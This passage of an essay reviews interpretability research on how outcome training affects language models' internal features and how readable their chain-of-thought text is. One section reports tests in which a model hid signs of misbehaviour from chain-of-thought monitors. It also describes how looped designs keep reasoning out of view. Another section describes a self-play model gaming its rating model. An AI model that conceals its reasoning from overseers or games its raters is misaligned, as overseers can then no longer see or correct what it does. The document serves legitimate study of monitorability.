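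Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, later trained new words for seven behaviours, including short, flattering and wrong answers. They measured how much each word closed the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples. If the usual answer has 41 sentences and the examples have 1, a word that shortens answers to 21 sentences closes half the gap. On average, the words closed 92 per cent of the gap.

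They then asked the model what each word meant. It described the word for wrong answers as "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers", although its training had included no definitions. To check such explanations, the researchers had another model summarise them, then replaced the word in the prompt with the summary. The summaries closed 83 per cent of the gap on average, but only 32 per cent for a word that made the model say "like" more often.

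Some explanations worked on models but made little sense to people. Gemma suggested "lack" as a synonym for a word trained to produce one-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median answer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms.

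The two models therefore share an association that people lack, but the concept behind it, brevity, is ordinary. The example also shows why an explanation that succeeds in this test, where the reader is a model, may not help a person. One of the trained concepts was less ordinary. It described answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than it assigns to a reference answer. Prompts containing the new word produced such answers 67 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for prompts that gave five examples instead. People can define this concept but might be unable to recognise an instance of it. The researchers tested it only on models.

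### Patterns that nobody had specified

Even a model trained only on human writing may pick up regularities that no writer noticed, and sparse autoencoders can help find them. In a study described by Peng and colleagues, Movva and colleagues looked for what makes people click on news headlines. They trained an autoencoder on embeddings of the headlines, selected the features that best predicted clicks, and used a language model to describe those features. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than alternatives such as asking a language model directly, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

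Researchers applied the same approach to the human judgements that developers use to train chatbots, and found that people often preferred toxic answers and tended to mark down answers that stressed environmental sustainability. Other researchers found features in protein models that predict how well a protein withstands heat.

Peng and colleagues call these concepts unknown because the researcher couldn't have named them in advance as the answer to the question, but the concepts may be familiar. For example, a researcher may understand surprise without knowing that it attracts clicks. The discovery is then a new fact about a familiar concept. Similarly, AlphaZero's unusual plans may come from giving new weights to ideas that grandmasters already have.

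### Teaching experts something new

Despite its weaknesses, the grandmaster study met a higher standard than these language-model studies. Schut and colleagues took concepts from inside the network, checked that they were new, and tested whether experts could learn them. None of the language-model studies did all three. The rotation method comes from inside the models, but it uses long-known trigonometry and wouldn't help people add faster. Raters judged the headline hypotheses, but rating a hypothesis as helpful doesn't show that the rater learned to make better predictions.

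Such a test is easier in chess, because strong programs can judge the moves and a large record of expert play is available for comparison. Most writing has no equivalent of the best move. Mathematics is a better candidate, since people can check a proof. But mathematicians who learned an idea from a model's proof would be learning from its output rather than its activations, as Go players did when they learned from programs' moves.

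Protein stability may be easier to use because laboratories can measure it. Researchers could take a feature that predicts stability and check that biochemists' existing methods don't already explain its success. They could then show examples of the feature to some biochemists and random examples to others, and ask both groups to predict the stability of new proteins.

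## What outcome training does to a text-trained model

Outcome training makes a language model somewhat more like AlphaZero, because the reward depends on the result and not on how a person would have reached it. In small models, it leaves most internal features in place and adds relatively few, some of which people can describe. Its effect on the chain of thought, the text a model writes before it answers, varies more. One model trained almost entirely on outcomes wrote reasoning that mixed languages and was hard to read, but the reasoning of several other models is easy to follow.

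The chain of thought is output, so its readability isn't evidence about the activations. A model could write clear English while its features become harder to describe, or the reverse. For example, Claude says it carries the 1 when it adds, but internally it uses a different method.

### Rewarding only the answer

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a pretrained model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained further on problems in mathematics, programming and logic, without showing it any worked solutions. The model received one reward for a correct final answer and another for putting its reasoning between the right markers. The developers left the reasoning itself unconstrained because they suspected that human ways of reasoning might keep the model from finding better ones.

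For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. The training algorithm then scored each answer against the others in its group:

A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

where r is the answer's reward. Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1, while the rest earn 0, ignoring the reward for format. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so a correct answer scores 1.73 and a wrong one −0.58. Training makes the text of the correct answers more probable, including the reasoning that led to them. A muddled passage gains as much as a clear one if both end in the right answer.

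Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. The algorithm penalised the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself. But the developers replaced that copy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so the penalty limited how fast the model could change more than how much it could change overall.

### Features before and after training

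To compare a model's features before and after such training, researchers use a crosscoder. This is a sparse autoencoder that reads the activations of two models at once and rebuilds both from one list of features. Each feature has a separate direction for each model. If the directions are d₀ in the original model and d₁ in the trained one, the feature's score is

‖d₁‖ / (‖d₀‖ + ‖d₁‖)

where ‖d‖ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. For d₀ = (1, 0) and d₁ = (3, 1), the score is 4/5 = 0.8, so the feature belongs mostly to the trained model. A score of 0.5 means that both models use it about equally, and a score near 0 means that training has almost removed it.

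In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) used this method on two Qwen models, with four and seven billion parameters. They trained one copy of each on outcomes and another copy on the same mathematics problems by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce a teacher model's full solutions. After both kinds of training, most features scored about 0.5. Supervised fine-tuning produced many features above 0.8, some of them close to 1, and nearly removed a fair number of the old ones. Outcome training left very few features at either extreme. A Llama model showed the same contrast.

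Shi and colleagues present these results as distributions and don't count how many features are new, kept or lost. The score also compares only the lengths of the two directions. A feature with the directions (3, 0) and (0, 3) would score 0.5, although the trained model represents it quite differently. Even if a direction stays the same, later layers may use it differently. Most features seem to survive outcome training, but this doesn't show that the model computes with them as it did before.

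Supervised training changed the features more than outcome training did. This is still surprising, because supervised training continues to train the model on text and so might be expected to preserve its original concepts better. Shi and colleagues suggest that supervised training forces the model to imitate every step of a solution, while outcome training strengthens whatever already leads to correct answers.

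They also followed the features during training, using five saved copies of each model. With supervised training, many of the 50 most distinctive features at an early stage were still in the top 50 later. With outcome training, the lists hardly overlapped until near the end. This result is less secure, because each comparison used a separately trained crosscoder, and Shi and colleagues warn that features from separate crosscoders aren't directly comparable. They built a three-model crosscoder for that reason, and it confirmed that outcome training adds far fewer distinctive features than supervised training does.

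### Features that help on other tasks

The outcome training covered only mathematics, but the models also improved in some other subjects. The smaller model's score on a test of common sense rose from 20.1 to 50.5 per cent, while the supervised copy scored 19.6 per cent. To find out why, Shi and colleagues collected questions from five general tests that the original model got wrong and the outcome-trained model got right. They then looked for features that were more active in the outcome-trained model on these questions in all five tests, and found 50 in the smaller model and 16 in the larger one.

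Setting these features to zero made the trained models lose 14 to 46 per cent of the correct answers they had gained, depending on the test. Setting them to a high value in the original models corrected 12.5 to 56 per cent of those models' wrong answers. Shi and colleagues conclude that the original models already had the necessary knowledge but didn't activate it.

The effects are large, but the questions are multiple choice, and the researchers chose ones that the original model always got wrong. Almost any strong disturbance would make some of those answers correct by luck. Equally strong changes to random features would show how much of the gain is due to luck. The evidence is stronger because the same features also had the expected effects on two tests that were not used to choose them.

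These experiments are relevant to the causal measure of readability, but not to whether people can describe the features. Shi and colleagues selected features by their effects across tasks and deliberately avoided tying them to particular words, so a feature can raise scores on five tests without anyone being able to say what it represents.

### Describing the new features

Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, tried to describe new features in words. They studied a three-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning that taught it to call external tools, such as a function that splits a list. Their crosscoder reserves some features for each model and shares the rest. In the dictionary they described, 819 of the 8,192 features are reserved for the trained model. The researchers set this share at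 10 per cent beforehand, so it doesn't measure how many features the training created.

For ten of the reserved features, a language model read the texts that most activated each feature and wrote a description. It then had to distinguish those texts from an equal number of random ones, using only the description. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

| Description (shortened) | Texts sorted correctly |
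|---|---:|
| Tool interactions and references to the past in a dialogue | 90% |
| Instructions to use tools for a user's request | 80% |
| Guidelines for tool calls | 80% |
| Using a tool with specific parameters | 80% |
| References to earlier turns of a conversation | 75% |
| Structure and syntax of a tool call | 70% |
| Requests that need external tools | 70% |
| Interacting with tools and outside programs | 55% |
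| Retrieving information by unique identifiers | 50% |
| Structured data input in dialogue systems | 50% |

Shportko and colleagues count a feature as interpretable if it scores at least 80 per cent. Four of the ten pass, and two do no better than guessing. The test is lenient because it asks for recognition of the same texts the description was based on. We have no comparable figure for the model's older features, so we can't tell whether the new ones are unusually hard to describe.

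Steering gave a stronger result. Amplifying a single reserved feature, taken from another of their dictionaries, raised the share of correct tool calls by 65 percentage points on 40 prompts. A call counted as correct if the model named one of the tools listed in the prompt. In their example, the prompt lists the tools but contains no clear request, and without amplification the model replies with a sensible question about what the user wants. With the feature amplified, it makes up a request about splitting a list of numbers and calls the tool for it. The feature seems to trigger the form of a tool call more than any judgement about when to make one, which fits the researchers' view that it detects a template. They don't claim that the training gave the model a wholly new ability.

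The clearest descriptions come from studies of models that learned to reason by imitation. In *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, Baek and Tegmark (2025) compared Qwen models with versions trained on text written by DeepSeek-R1, a successor to R1-Zero. Again most features were shared. The features specific to the trained versions included some for doubting a line of reasoning, often marked by the word "wait", and some for checking a calculation. Amplifying one feature made a model deliberate at length about "What is 5-1?". *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) looks for similar features in a Llama model trained the same way.

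These models learned by predicting text, so outcome training didn't produce their new features. But that text came from a model shaped by such training, and learning to predict it produced features with ordinary names. Outcome training can also reward methods familiar to people, such as stopping to check their work.

### Reasoning in two languages

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning text was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. It attributes the mixing to the many languages in the pretraining data. During training the model also began to use the word "wait" much more often when it reconsidered a step, although this training included no examples of doing so. It had presumably picked up this recognisably human habit from its pretraining text.

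*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) suggests how rewarding correct answers can encourage a model to mix languages. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, mixing on English mathematics problems rose from 25 to 100 per cent during training. Among answers to the same question, those that switched languages tended to earn higher rewards than those that did not, so the algorithm made switching more likely, even though nobody had rewarded it directly.

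Mixing languages may also make the reasoning text reflect the model's activations more closely. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) finds that the mixture of languages in the text mirrors the mixture in the model's internal representations. If this is right, forcing a model to reason in one language would make its text easier for a user to read but a slightly less direct record of what the network is doing. The paper doesn't trace how the mixing arises in training.

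DeepSeek deliberately made its next model, R1, more readable. It first trained the model on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), these included reasoning from R1-Zero that human annotators had corrected. During outcome training, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. If 180 of the 200 words in an answer to an English question are English, that reward is 0.9. This reward made the model perform worse, though apparently only slightly.

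R1-Zero's training didn't reward readability and could have moved the model a long way from its starting point, but the problem its developers describe is still a mixture of two human languages, English and Chinese, rather than a private code. The mixture is inconvenient for many readers, but someone who knows both languages, or has a translator, may be able to follow it.

### How readable is reasoning text?

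*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) reports little sign that chains of thought were hard to follow or incomplete in five reasoning models, including R1. A language model gave each chain of thought two ratings from 0 to 4, one for whether a person with the user's language skills could follow it and one for whether it contained all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. The models averaged 97.3% to 99.9% of the maximum for readability and 95.3% to 99.4% for completeness. R1 occasionally switched to Chinese but still scored 99.2% for readability.

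The rater gave much lower scores to text that the researchers had deliberately scrambled or shortened, so it doesn't give everything a high score. But the rater is a model, and it may rate some passages as easier to understand than a person would. The researchers also used only correct answers to hard problems, to avoid counting confused attempts, which may be the hardest to read. They acknowledge that their scores could be too high for other kinds of task.

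In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), participants found R1's reasoning less predictable, less comprehensible and more tiring to read than summaries of it, later explanations of it, or correct steps generated by an algorithm. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) also reports significant differences between R1's text and the algorithm's. Small models still learned more from R1's text than from the versions people preferred.

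These low ratings are compatible with the high scores from Google DeepMind, whose rubric allows repetition and false starts as long as a reader can follow them. A tired participant will mark them down. A person's rough notes would probably also score lower than a tidy algorithm. To show that outcome training caused the low ratings, one would have to compare R1's text with that of a similar model without such training.

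In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) asked whether reasoning text is useful to a weaker model. They took about 84,000 chains of thought from 12 open models and gave small language models increasingly long opening portions of each, from a few per cent up to the whole. They recorded how often the small models reached the right answer, averaged over all the lengths. Text that spells out its steps should score higher on this test than text that skips them.

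The most accurate model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, came eleventh out of 12 in usefulness. Roytburg and colleagues report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and usefulness and see a conflict between the two. But Kimi K2 and R1, which tied for third in accuracy, came first and third in usefulness. Correlating only the 12 models' overall ranks gives about −0.17, which could easily be chance. The models also differ in size, design and training, so even a reliable correlation wouldn't show that outcome training was responsible.

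GPT-OSS-120B appears in both studies. The Google DeepMind rater scored it 99.7 per cent for being easy to follow and 96.7 per cent for including the necessary reasoning. Its sentences can be clear and still leave out steps that a capable reader can fill in but a small model can't.

### GPT-6 Astra

A chain of thought may also be readable but uninformative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026) says the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include signs of misbehaviour there. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages inside ordinary-looking text, and on its other tests Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol.

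OpenAI doesn't say why monitoring became harder, so Astra isn't evidence that outcome training makes reasoning text less informative. Another possible cause is the model's design. In *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*, the journalist Jeremy Kahn (2026) reports that part of Astra's network is looped, which means that activations pass through the same layers several times before the model writes anything. This makes a model cheaper to run, but some of its reasoning never becomes text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. He expects that monitoring may become harder anyway, for reasons unrelated to such design changes. Several safety researchers worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the method further.

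Looping would move reasoning from the chain of thought into the activations. Researchers would then depend more on features, probes and methods like the Jacobian lens, which so far recover only part of what a network does.

Those who expect reasoning text to stay readable have a good argument when problems are hard. A model can do only so much computation before each token, so it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Emmons and colleagues rely on this when they test only difficult tasks. The limit on computation explains why the model needs to write something. To conclude that people will understand the text, one also has to argue that the model can already reason in human language and would gain little by inventing a replacement. However, the reward doesn't depend on readability, so any change that helps the model answer correctly may spread, as language mixing did.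 Both tendencies can be present, and developers can shift the balance, as DeepSeek did with its language reward.

### Self-play with language models

DeepSeek's training still used questions with known answers, but self-play can remove the need for them. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which one model writes instructions as the Challenger and answers them as the Solver. A second model rates the answers.

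For each instruction, the Solver writes several answers. Suppose they score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, an average of 0.5. Training makes the best answer more probable because it beat the average by 0.3. The Challenger is rewarded when the Solver does badly. If the average over all current instructions is 0.7, the Solver scored 0.2 lower than usual on this one, so training makes the Challenger more likely to write others like it. The instructions therefore become more difficult as the Solver improves. In one example from 500 rounds into training, the Challenger asked how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones. By 1,500 rounds, it was asking for a new programming language in under 1,000 characters.

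In some experiments the Solver learned to answer most instructions in the programming language Python, because the rating model gave such answers high scores. Kuba and colleagues added a reward for quality. A copy of the original model assessed this quality, considering among other things whether the user would understand the answer. They also penalised the model for moving away from its starting point. Without this penalty, they explain, the Challenger might produce meaningless strings that defeat the Solver.

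The experiment started with a three-billion-parameter Llama model already trained to follow instructions. After self-play, the model beat the original in 40.6 per cent of comparisons, as judged by another model. Ordinary reinforcement learning on existing instructions reached 40.9 per cent. The original would beat itself in a third of comparisons, with the rest split between ties and losses.

The training in *Absolute Zero* (2025) is closer to chess. A pretrained model invents small programming tasks and then solves them, and a computer checks the tasks by running the code. This check has the same role as the rules of chess, which determine the winner without human judgment.

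We can't tell from win rates or correct programs what happens to a model's features. Kuba and colleagues judge Language Self-Play by the model's answers rather than its activations. A crosscoder could compare the model before and after self-play, as with other outcome training.

### Why these models start from human text

An untrained chess network can learn from the results of its games because even random moves sometimes end in checkmate, which soon gives it both wins and losses. But if an untrained language model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and the correct answer consists of five particular ones, its random output will be right on average once in 10²⁵ attempts. All 16 answers in a group would then earn the same reward, so the model would have no better answer to learn from. Pretraining on human text makes correct answers common enough for the model to learn from the reward.

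This limits what outcome training can show about the human-data explanation. If the features stay mostly the same, the model may be keeping what it learned from people. But the convergence view predicts the same result, because rewarding a model for solving problems should preserve the concepts that help solve them. The studies of features also used small models and fairly narrow training in mathematics or tool use, so their results may not apply to models that have had far more training.

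A loss of readability would be more informative but still ambiguous. If features became steadily harder to describe as outcome training continued, human text would look more important to readability. But the model would also be getting stronger, and on Olah's view that alone could make it harder to read.
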